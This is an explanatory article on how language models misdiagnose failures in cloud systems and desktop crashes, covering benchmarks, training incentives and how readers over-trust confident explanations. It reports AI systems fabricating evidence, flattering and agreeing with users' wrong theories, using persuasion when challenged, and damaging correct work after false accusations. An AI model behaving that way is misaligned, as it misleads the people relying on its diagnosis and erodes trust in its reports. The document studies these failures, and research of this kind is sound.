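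People also misreport their own reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes 1977 experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which subjects gave plausible reasons for their choices that did not match how they had made them. Researchers are now studying whether training can make models' accounts more accurate, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025).

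For now, a user who suspects a false account will learn little by questioning the model further. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) points out that a model may invent a story, sincerely repeat secondhand information about itself, or consistently misreport itself, and that all three can produce the same transcript.

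## How often do language models misdiagnose failures, and in what ways?

Published cases can't give an error rate, because somebody picked each one for being interesting. To measure how often models misdiagnose failures, researchers need many failures whose causes they already know, so they often cause the failures themselves.

### How a root cause benchmark works

In a typical root cause benchmark, researchers introduce a fault into a working system, for example by overloading the processor that one program runs on, and record what they did and when. They then give a model the data the system produced around that time, ask it for the root cause, and compare its answer with their record.

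The data, called telemetry, comes in three kinds. Metrics are regular measurements, such as how busy a processor is. Logs are messages that programs write as they run. Traces track a single request from program to program and show how long each step took. A cloud service may consist of dozens of small programs that call one another, so a fault in one often causes slowness or errors in several others. The model has to work back from those symptoms to the program or machine where the fault began.

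Several of the studies below use OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 failures in a telecom system, a bank and an online market. The model may have to identify which component failed, why, and when the failure started. An answer counts as fully correct only if every requested item is right, with any start time accurate to within a minute. The benchmark has more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry, far more than a model can read at once, so the model usually works as an agent that writes code to search it.

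Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) lists a first result, now outdated, of 11.34 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using an agent called RCA-Agent in January 2025.

### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

Riddell and colleagues wanted to study the models' reasoning separately from their ability to search data. They gave each model a list of alerts already extracted from the telemetry and a map of how the system's parts depend on one another. The map was either included in the question or available through tools the model could call. The model had to name the three most likely root causes in order, giving the component, the type of fault and the path by which the fault spread for each.

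The study included 48,000 such diagnoses, which took 228 days of running time. The six models ranged from the small Llama 3.2 to the much larger Command R+. Of the failures, 152 came from GAIA, a dataset recorded on a test system called MicroSS, and 148 came from OpenRCA's online market. The table compares the best model, Qwen 3 32B, with random guessing. An answer counts as right if it names both the component and the type of fault.

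| Failures | First answer right | Random guess | One of three answers right | Three random guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA | 31% | 2% | 36% | 6% |
| OpenRCA market | 3.5% | 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.4% |

Qwen did far better than chance, but an engineer who acted on its first answer would usually have repaired the wrong thing. It sometimes did worse than chance at identifying the type of fault alone. GAIA has five types, so three different random guesses would include the right one 60 percent of the time, while Qwen's three answers included it 51 percent of the time when it received everything at once. The comparison is slightly unfair to Qwen, because a model can sensibly propose the same type of fault in three different places.

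Letting the models investigate step by step seldom made their diagnoses more accurate, and the smallest models often got stuck. Removing the traces often helped. Riddell and colleagues noticed that the models focused on which program had called which and overlooked other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine.

From a sample of 170 write-ups, they drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures. Six of them bear directly on the faults in the assistant's reply about the crashing desktop:

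| Failure | What the model does | What it would look like for the desktop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert, measurement or log entry that isn't in the data | "The memory test found errors", when it found none |
| Confused provenance | Blames the component that reported a problem instead of its source | Blaming the graphics driver because the error message names it |
| Temporal misordering | Names a cause that came after its effect | Blaming an update installed after the first crash |
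| Spurious causal attribution | Claims a causal link that neither the data nor the system's structure supports | Blaming a drive that the game never uses |
| Anchoring | Settles early on one hypothesis and neglects the others | Considering nothing but the memory |
| Invalid inference | Draws a conclusion by a logical fallacy | "Unstable memory crashes games, so the crashes confirm it" |

The other ten include misreading a metric, picking evidence arbitrarily, keeping a belief after evidence contradicts it, and going over the same plan repeatedly.

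Each write-up contained about five of these failures on average, as judged by GPT-5. The most common group was poorly supported claims: fabricated evidence, evidence too weak for the conclusion, events placed in the wrong order, and spurious claims about cause. Arithmetic mistakes were rare. Confused provenance and other errors specific to diagnosis were about as common in large models as in small ones, which Riddell and colleagues attribute to a lack of expert knowledge.

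The failures that best predicted a wrong answer were anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update a belief. These were not the most common failures. When one of them was present, a correct answer was at least 45 percent less likely than when it was absent. Invalid inference was not in this group, so a formal fallacy seems to have been a weaker warning sign than a narrow search.

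Oddly, confused provenance was associated with *more* correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to how they counted. They counted a write-up as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as flawed if any was flawed, so the error and the right answer could be in different hypotheses. The same counting may exaggerate anchoring's harm, because a model that offers three versions of one idea has fewer chances to be right.

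### Misread data and unfinished searches

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) included searching in the task. They ran RCA-Agent on all 335 OpenRCA failures with each of five models, for a total of 1,675 runs. The share of fully correct answers ranged from 3.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 12.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They then had Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, go through the records with yes-or-no questions such as whether the agent had mistaken a symptom for the root cause. The researchers checked every classification and ended up with 12 types of pitfall:

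- In 71 percent of runs, the agent misread what the data meant and told a coherent story that the values didn't support.
- In 64 percent, it skipped a relevant component or measurement, for instance by studying processor metrics and never looking at the network.
- In 40 percent, it took a symptom for the root cause, typically by stopping at the first anomaly it found.
- In 19 percent, it accepted a finding without checking it against another kind of data.

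The remaining pitfalls were mostly practical problems, such as broken code, time-zone mistakes and running out of memory. The first pitfall, which Kim and colleagues call "hallucination", is closer to bad reasoning than to an invented fact, because the data were real.

Kim and colleagues tried two prompts on 70 of the bank failures, and neither helped Claude Sonnet 4 much. One warned the model about common pitfalls, and the other made it write out a hypothesis for each kind of measurement. The second prompt broadened the search, but the model still misread what it found and repeated mistakes it had just acknowledged in its reasoning. This was a weak test of accuracy, because a model that gets about 4 percent of the bank failures right would solve only about three of the 70 without either prompt.

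All five models showed the two most common pitfalls at similarly high rates, and Kim and colleagues conclude from this that the main bottleneck is the agent's design. But every model in the study used the same agent, so the similarity could equally come from a weakness the models share. Scores from newer models suggest that both the agent's design and the model matter.

### Restating the symptom

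Most people who ask an assistant about a failure give it a paragraph describing what went wrong, not gigabytes of telemetry. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *CloudIR-Bench*. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, removed any sentence that gave away the cause, and asked eight models to infer the cause from the title and a summary.

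Researchers checked 375 of the proposed root causes by hand, 125 each from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Only 99 (26.4 percent) were correct. Seven of those matched the engineers' explanation precisely, and nearly all the other correct answers left out details.

Engineers often describe a root cause in the form "A due to B", where A is the problem that users saw and B is what caused it. Many of the models' wrong answers repeated A, which was already in the summary, and missed B. In one incident, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, the equipment that spreads traffic across servers. The model's answer was a failure in the file upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database".

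The first half of that answer repeats the question, and the second half lists most of the places where an online service can break. Telling the desktop's owner that games crash because the system is unstable has the same fault.

Automatic scoring can give such answers high scores. Studies of incident reports often count the words a model's answer shares with the engineers' explanation, or use a language model to measure how similar the two texts are. The file upload answer scored well because both texts contained phrases like "file upload". On BERTScore, one of these similarity measures, GPT-4.1 averaged about 80 to 82 out of 100 on each company's incidents, but only 34 of its 125 hand-checked answers were right. A high similarity score in a study or an advertisement is therefore weak evidence that a model finds causes.

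The 26.4 percent also needs careful reading because the models had so little evidence. The summary of the file upload incident didn't mention a load balancer, so even an experienced engineer could only have guessed at the cause. The sensible reply would have been that the summary didn't contain enough evidence, but Tran and colleagues counted answers that declined to name a cause as incorrect. Only 16 of the 276 incorrect answers did this, so the models nearly always named a cause anyway.

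### Scores in 2026

Scores on OpenRCA have risen a good deal since the first results. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) ran RCA-Agent with GPT-5.2. The agent got 28 percent of the bank failures fully right, 29 percent of the telecom failures, and 11 and 17 percent on two copies of the online market, which comes to about 22 percent of all 335 failures. The *OpenRCA* page on LLM Stats, a site that tracks model scores, lists 34.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

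*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, August 2026) reports the highest scores. It compared RCA-Agent with Codex and Claude Code, general agents built for programming by OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.5 in Codex got 44.9 percent of cases fully right, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, got 46.1 percent. The study left out the most expensive models, such as Claude Opus.

They also built OpsHarness, an add-on that stores notes on a particular system. After each diagnosis, it receives the true cause and records what would have helped, such as which measurements are always noisy. With these notes, GPT-5.5 averaged 58 percent across the three OpenRCA systems.

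| Model and agent | Failures tested | Fully correct | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RCA-Agent | All 335 | 11% | Microsoft |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, RCA-Agent | All 335 | 12.5% | Kim and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, RCA-Agent | All 335 | 22% | Gopal and Krishnan |
| GPT-5.5, RCA-Agent | Last fifth | 32% | Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Last fifth | 45% | Huang and colleagues |
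| GPT-5.5, Codex with OpsHarness | Last fifth | 58% | Huang and colleagues |

The first four rows use the same basic agent, and the score nearly triples as the models improve. This counts against the idea that the agent's design was the main obstacle. The design still matters, though. Moving to Codex raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4's score on OpenRCA by 8 points.

The rows are only roughly comparable. Huang and colleagues kept the earlier failures for training and tested on about 67, so chance could shift a score of 45 percent by about 12 points either way. They also weighted the three systems equally, which raises their averages because the online market, the hardest system, has the most failures.

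Knowledge of the particular system seems to improve diagnosis as much as a better model does. Gopal and Krishnan had GPT-5.2 compare its mistakes on one copy of the online market with the right answers, then use them to write rules for telling faults apart. On the second copy, the rules raised the number of fully correct answers from 11 to 28 out of 78. They also cite RCAFlow, another diagnostic system, which scored 40 percent on the bank failures with a set of expert rules and 12.5 percent without them.

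In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent investigating a delay at about 02:15 in the telecom system concluded that network errors on one machine were the cause, because their count had jumped the most. An engineer who knew the system would have ignored that jump, since the count is always erratic under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere, whose reading had risen by less, but from almost zero.

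General advice about how to diagnose failures can make a model's answers worse. Gopal and Krishnan's own agent followed a fixed five-step procedure, which included preferring the component whose trouble began earliest. When they deleted this instruction, fully correct answers on the second copy of the market rose from 11 to 19 out of 78. Causes come before their effects, but Gopal and Krishnan suggest that the data often begins while the system is still recovering from the previous fault, so the earliest anomaly belongs to a different failure. The result comes from a single run, and they don't claim it is statistically reliable.

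Other benchmarks give a wide range of results. Traversal built *ORCA-Bench* with researchers from Cornell Tech and Columbia University. Even the best models it tested found the root cause only 25 percent of the time and named an implausible one in up to 40 percent of incidents. Traversal sells AI for diagnosing failures, so it has an interest in showing that general models fall short, but its benchmark is one of the larger ones, with 1,079 incidents.

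*Executable Ground Truth* (C and Yashwanth) asked six models to find and repair faulty code, then ran the repaired program to see whether the failure was gone. Three models that reason before answering each fixed the code in all five incidents. The other three fixed one each, mostly because they never finished. Five incidents are too few for a reliable rate, but running the repaired program is a much better check than comparing texts.

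No OpenRCA score seems to be public yet for models released in autumn 2026, which may well do better than GPT-5.5. The closest evidence on a recent model is about software bugs. Snorkel AI, a data company, found that Claude Opus 5 debugged better than any other model it tested but still failed about four in ten of the company's difficult software tasks. Faulty inference caused 35 percent of the 77 failures, while trouble with tools caused only 10 percent. If this is typical, better tools alone won't remove most of the remaining errors.

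### What the scores leave out

These benchmarks are easier than real troubleshooting in some respects. A benchmark failure usually has one fault, or two at most, and somebody has already established that something is wrong. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) points out that benchmarks also fix the period to examine and often supply the fault's start time. Gopal and Krishnan gave their own agent the right half-hour and the number of root causes in it. During a real outage, an engineer may have to work all of this out, perhaps while two unrelated faults produce overlapping symptoms.

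In other respects the benchmarks are harder. An engineer would find it useful to know which component had failed, even if the assistant got the starting time wrong by two minutes, but OpenRCA would not count that answer as fully correct if the task required the time. The models also have only recorded data to work from, so they can't restart a program, undo a change or ask a colleague what happened.

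The studies by Riddell, Kim, Tran and their colleagues also don't show how well people would do on the same failures, so we can't tell from them whether an engineer new to the system would do better than an error rate of 55 percent. Engineers misdiagnose failures too. Huang and colleagues describe one at a large cloud company who saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, the engineer learned that repairing the database had not helped. An overloaded processor in another part of the system was slowing everything down, and the fall in sessions was incidental.

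Language models produced much of the evidence about how models go wrong. GPT-5 labelled the failures in Riddell and colleagues' study, and two of the researchers reviewed only 30 of its 3,073 write-ups, though they reported high agreement. Gopal and Krishnan used GPT-5.2 to explain its own mistakes. The model had access to the right answers, and they acknowledge that a model with such access can build a convincing chain of evidence that nobody could have followed without knowing the answer. The counts of right and wrong answers on OpenRCA are more reliable because they depend on a recorded fault rather than a judge's opinion.

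A right answer can rest on bad reasoning. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) lists the evidence needed to establish each root cause and measures how often a model collects all of it. In one test system, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 68 percent of investigations but gathered the full evidence in only 39 percent. So in at least 29 percent of investigations, it was right without collecting all the listed evidence, usually because it stopped too early. A few of these answers rested on valid evidence missing from the list, but not enough to change the overall finding.

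*DataTrace* (2026) cites a study of software-writing agents in which 0.5 to 23.2 percent of successful repairs, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unchecked process. It also cites OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to the OpenRCA benchmark, whose developers found that many correct answers were not properly grounded in the data.

A correct diagnosis helps whoever has to fix the system even if the model reached it through faulty reasoning, but a model that guesses familiar faults correctly may be wrong about an unusual one. Accuracy scores count these guesses as correct, so they probably understate how often the reasoning is faulty.

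None of these benchmarks covers home computers. The desktop's owner has no traces and few metrics, so the assistant's only evidence is what the owner thought to mention. CloudIR-Bench is the closest to this situation. But the internet is full of advice about crashing games, while few people outside a bank know how its servers behave. The lack of data should make the owner's problem harder to diagnose and the public advice should make it easier, so the scores can't be turned into an error rate for questions like the owner's.

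### Claude on call

Companies already use models for this work, and their accounts are more favourable than the benchmarks. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes how Claude handles failures in the system that automatically builds and tests the company's code. When an alert seems serious, one copy of Claude sends others to search the logs, metrics and recent changes, then posts a report for the engineers.

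One evening, a colleague told Malhotra that about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a new feature that morning, and said it would be safe to switch it off. The colleague did, and three minutes later Claude reported that error rates were back to normal. Switching the feature off was an intervention, so timing isn't the only evidence for the diagnosis.

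Malhotra reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and that in the fastest cases it names the root cause within four minutes. Claude begins each investigation by reading a log of past incidents and their causes, and for one kind of bug it follows a 617-line guide based on how Malhotra investigates. This use of local knowledge fits the large gains that Huang and colleagues, and Gopal and Krishnan, got from system-specific notes. A company's failures also tend to resemble its earlier ones, which makes them easier to diagnose than failures in a benchmark's unfamiliar system.

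Malhotra once drew a conclusion from a settings file before looking at the measurements. In the log, Claude wrote a lesson about this: "query the data first, then theorize."

Anthropic sells the product the article describes, and the article ends with instructions for buying it. The article's figures measure speed, and Malhotra concedes that Claude "doesn't always get it right the first time" but doesn't say how often it gets it wrong. Palcuie's repeated corrections about the lost cache suggest that experience at the company is mixed. The article would be much easier to compare with the benchmarks if it included a count of the first reports that gave the wrong cause.

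## Why do models state untested causes as settled, and why do readers believe them?

The assistant told the desktop's owner that the crashes "confirm" unstable memory, when this was only an untested guess. Calling the diagnosis a guess would have done less harm, because the owner would have known to check it. Models can add such warnings, but how often they do depends heavily on the question.

### Caution that depends on the question

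*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) measured how often models show causal caution, which means withholding a causal verdict that the evidence doesn't support and saying why. Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies that adopted generative AI and then saw an improvement, such as faster report writing or fewer meetings. In each scenario, something other than the AI could explain the improvement. For instance, a company might have adopted AI because it already wanted fewer meetings.

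Okumura tested each scenario in two versions. The academic version contained the figures or findings and a request to examine them "from the perspective of causal relationships". The practical version was a request for business advice, such as how to present the benefits of AI to a board. Okumura gave both versions to four models, ten times each, and collected 480 responses.

Each response got a score from 0 to 3. The examples here apply the scale to the desktop.

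| Score | What the response does | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Treats a correlation as a cause, with no reservation | "The memory profile is crashing your games." |
| 1 | Adds only a vague reservation | "It's the profile, though every computer is different." |
| 2 | Names a specific alternative explanation | "You may be using the profile mostly for games that crash more anyway." |
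| 3 | Explains what comparison or experiment the verdict would need | "To find out, compare crash rates in the same game with the profile on and off." |

Okumura counted a response as keeping causal caution if it scored 2 or 3. In a second experiment, Okumura reran the practical versions and followed every response with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The last column shows how many of the responses that first scored 0 or 1 then rose to 2 or 3.

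| Model | Cautious, academic version | Cautious, practical version | Lapsed responses that recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 71% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the prompts being compared are not well matched. Okumura writes in the main text that both versions presented identical statistics, yet five of the six practical prompts in the appendix contain none. In one of them, a supervisor has ordered a department to adopt generative AI, and the user asks how to draw up the plan. A careful adviser might still ask whether AI will help, but the prompt contains no data to be cautious about.

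The scenario about report writing is the exception. Its practical prompt repeats the key figure, a 40 percent cut in writing time, and includes the question "How should we judge this?" All 30 responses from the two Claude models and GPT 5.5 were cautious, as were 4 of the 10 from Gemini. In the other five scenarios, 1 of the 200 responses from the four models was cautious.

Okumura suggests that the wording of the question explains the difference, because "How should we judge this?" leaves the decision open while the other prompts treat it as made. The missing statistics would explain the result equally well, and a single scenario can't show which explanation is right. The study is therefore better evidence that models seldom question the belief behind a request than that they notice weak evidence and ignore it. For example, an owner who asks "How far should I raise the voltage to fix my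 unstable memory?" already believes that more voltage will fix it.

There are other reasons to be careful about applying the results to technical faults. All the scenarios are about business, and all the prompts were in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 scored every response, including its own. Okumura, the study's only author, rescored 50 responses without seeing Opus's scores and agreed with 90 percent of them, but all 50 were Opus's own practical responses. Withholding a verdict was the right answer in every scenario, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show whether asking models to reconsider makes them more discerning or only more hesitant.

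### Unable to tell, or able but silent

A model may state a guess as settled because it can't detect that the evidence is weak, or because it detects the weakness but leaves it out of the answer. A better prompt could fix the second problem but won't fix the first.

Okumura's results mostly suggest that the models left alternative explanations out of their first answers. When asked to reconsider, the models came up with confounders and other alternatives, though the request didn't mention any. They evidently had the relevant knowledge when they first answered.

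Some of this may be compliance, because a request to reconsider hints that the first answer was wrong. Models can give in to such hints even when they were right. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is about agents that damage correct work after a false accusation. Okumura didn't test a neutral request such as "think again", which would have helped measure this effect. Pushing back can also lead a model to defend its answer. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes and the model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques.

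More evidence of omission comes from the probabilities that a model computes for its possible answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, extracted these from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and from a version of GPT-4o on trivia. They then calculated the AUC, which is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the model gave the right one a higher probability. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so their probabilities held information about which answers were doubtful.

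Little of that kind of information reaches the text. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how models word their answers, 75.3 percent of the wrong answers had no hedge, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". The AUC for the models' unprompted hedging was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged answers 40 percent. A hedge is therefore a modest warning, but answers without one are still often wrong.

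Other failures look more like inability. The models that rated useless medicines as effective had the full patient records, though they had no room to write out the counts. Many of the agents that investigated cloud failures misread their data, and a misread measurement gives a model no reason to doubt the conclusion it drew. Asking a model to reconsider an ordinary diagnosis will therefore probably bring out alternatives it could already have given, but it can't be relied on to correct a misreading.

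### Training that rewards a definite answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern it can learn, so it gets some of them wrong, and Kalai and colleagues prove lower bounds on how often. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The cause of one owner's crashes is a little like such a birthday because no training text records it, though general knowledge about computers can narrow it down.

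Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

Under this kind of scoring, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. In the invented figures for the desktop, the most likely cause was a driver bug, at 42 percent. A model that always answered "driver bug" would average 0.42 points, although it would be wrong more often than right.

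The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and take off t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50 percent, a wrong answer costs one point, so naming the driver would average 0.42 − 0.58, or −0.16. The model would do better to admit that it didn't know.

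This is a mathematical argument about incentives, and the paper doesn't measure how much such tests have shaped actual models. It fits what Tran and colleagues saw in CloudIR-Bench, where declining to name a cause counted as an error and the models almost never declined. But this kind of scoring is better at explaining why models name a cause than why they sound sure of it, because a test that checks only the final answer would give "probably a driver bug" the same point as "a driver bug".

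Training on human preferences may explain why models state untested causes so confidently. After initial training, developers often train a model further on people's judgments of its answers. To do this at scale, they build a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this preference.

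*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models for a bias against expressed uncertainty. Every one scored a blunt wrong answer higher than the same wrong answer with some uncertainty added. The hedged version should have scored higher, because it at least warns the reader. When the right answer was the hedged one, the reward models' accuracy in picking it out fell by an average of 22.6 percent. The experiment doesn't show how much this bias affects an assistant's replies.

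People also prefer answers that agree with them, according to research summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). One public incident suggests that training on users' approval can change a model quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

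### Adopting the user's theory

People who ask for help with a fault often include a theory about its cause. "My memory seems unstable, and games keep crashing" contains a guess and an observation, but a model may treat both as facts.

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) tested this on ten real repair problems from online forums, adding to each a plausible but wrong theory written as if it came from the user. The system chose the user's wrong theory in two of the ten cases, and its average score fell from 80 to 76 out of 100. The effect is mild, but the sample is tiny, and Marozzo and Liò built the system to keep users' theories apart from their observations, a safeguard that an ordinary assistant lacks.

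*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gave software agents a plausible but wrong explanation of a bug. One agent rewrote the function identified in the explanation, even though this contradicted what the agent had already found. Models seem more likely to accept a wrong claim when it is repeated. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they reliably answered correctly, but told them that the user believed a wrong answer. All three agreed with the user more often when the user stated the opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. In a long troubleshooting conversation, an owner can easily repeat a theory many times.

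### Settling on the first theory

Models also fix on their own theories, which Riddell and colleagues counted as anchoring. Which theory they fix on may depend on the order of the evidence. *CLIMB* (2026) used medical consultations in which the patient had two equally serious conditions. GPT-5.6 was about twice as likely to identify the condition whose signs came up first as it was to identify the other, although it was instructed not to stop at one diagnosis.

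*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes another medical example of anchoring. A model noticed that a patient was taking two drugs that people with HIV often take. It assumed the reverse, that a patient taking these drugs had HIV, and stuck to a diagnosis of a cancer associated with the virus. Doctors also prescribe the drugs after chemotherapy and transplants, and it was more likely that the patient's earlier lymphoma had returned.

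In their main experiment, Marozzo and Liò tested whether more thought or more information helps. They used 100 electrical, hydraulic and mechanical cases whose outcomes were known from the forum. Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnosed each case by several methods, some of which let it question a simulated user. A diagnosis scored 100 if it named the right part and the right failure, and less if it came close. The last column gives the score of the best cause the model considered, whether or not the model chose it.

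| Method | Average number of questions | Final diagnosis | Best cause considered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate answer | 0 | 67.3 | 81.2 |
| Comparison of causes before answering | 0 | 67.5 | 81.0 |
| Up to five questions | 5.0 | 72.3 | 83.3 |
| Tree of Thoughts, which explores many lines of reasoning | 2.5 | 61.5 | 84.0 |
| Marozzo and Liò's own system | 5.2 | 79.2 | 89.2 |

Comparing causes without asking the user questions made almost no difference. Asking questions seemed to help, although the margins of error overlap. Tree of Thoughts considered an average of 21 causes per case but produced the worst diagnoses. The models often had a better cause on their list than the one they chose. Marozzo and Liò caution that this isn't always poor judgment, because the conversation may have lacked the fact needed to identify the right cause. Gemini also played the user and graded the answers,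 which is another reason not to rely heavily on small differences.

An assistant in a chat window can't swap a memory module or play a game for an hour, so any cause it names starts out untested. It could still say so and state its assumptions, but models rarely do. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that lacked necessary context. In 471 attempts to answer them, models stated an assumption or mentioned the gap only 27 times, and 52 percent of the attempts were wrong.

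### Longer answers and lower guard

Readers can't easily make up for all this, because they struggle to tell good explanations from bad ones. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 participants a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions each, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. When participants read the models' normal explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 or more on the same questions.

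Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were more confident when the text was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those that gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

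Readers were much less confident when a response included "I am not sure" than when it included "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, readers were better at judging the answers. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, though, probably because most of them didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The desktop's owner may also lack that knowledge, but can respond to doubt by running a test.

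Hedges help only if they mark the statements that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with an AI partner that sometimes made mistakes. When the experimenters hedged exactly the wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59 to 34 percent, and acceptance of correct statements barely changed. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct statements, and the hedges had no statistically significant effect.

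### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation could in principle help readers catch a mistake by giving them something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 participants. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of an invented AI system, which was wrong half the time. The system's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants agreed with the system.

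| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, as a useful aid should. Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided.

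Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the system gave no sources and its answer was right, 71 percent of participants wanted to ask one after an answer alone, but only 28 percent did after an answer with an explanation. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 65 and 28 percent. Someone who reads a wrong diagnosis that sounds complete may therefore not ask the question that would reveal the error.

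Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 70 percent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it didn't. The comparison is rough because only three questions had contradictions, and they may have differed from the others in difficulty.

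Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the system was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

### People who debug with an assistant

Bo and colleagues studied a task closer to fault-finding than answering trivia questions. They had 24 students try to repair two faulty machine learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. With the correcting chatbot, students closed an average of 49 percent of the performance gap between the faulty program and a repaired one. With the agreeable chatbot, they closed 5 percent, which was not distinguishable from no improvement.

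The students rated both chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 didn't notice that one was more agreeable. One student followed the agreeable chatbot through several rounds of useless code and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Another student rejected a chatbot's accurate correction and then rated that chatbot as unreliable.

The gap between the chatbots is probably larger than the difference between ordinary assistants. The researchers designed one to agree with mistakes, and the other had a hidden step that compared the student's ideas with the known solutions. Still, the students were poor at telling which chatbot was helping them, which suggests that how reliable an assistant seems is a poor guide to whether its diagnosis is right.

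Programmers' stated trust in an AI can also differ from how often they follow its advice. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants gave the highest trust ratings when explanations were most elaborate, but they rejected more of the recommendations that came with those explanations. They followed the AI most often when its explanations were moderately detailed. More detail may have given them more to object to. The result doesn't show whether the recommendations they rejected were the bad ones.

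Marozzo and Liò had ten technically trained people try several assistants on their own problems. On a five-point scale, their trust in the solution averaged 2.9 for an assistant that answered immediately and 4.5 for one that asked questions and compared causes. Some extra trust was reasonable, because the second assistant had also done better on the forum cases. But nobody checked whether the participants trusted its right answers more than its wrong ones.

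*JustDiag!* (2026) presents a tool for root cause analysis and warns that operators who trust such tools too much could spread wrong diagnoses through systems where mistakes have serious consequences. The tool displays evidence, alternatives and uncertainty instead of a single answer, which gives operators more to check. But the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggests that the display could also raise operators' trust in wrong diagnoses if they read it without checking it.

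### When an explanation exposes the error

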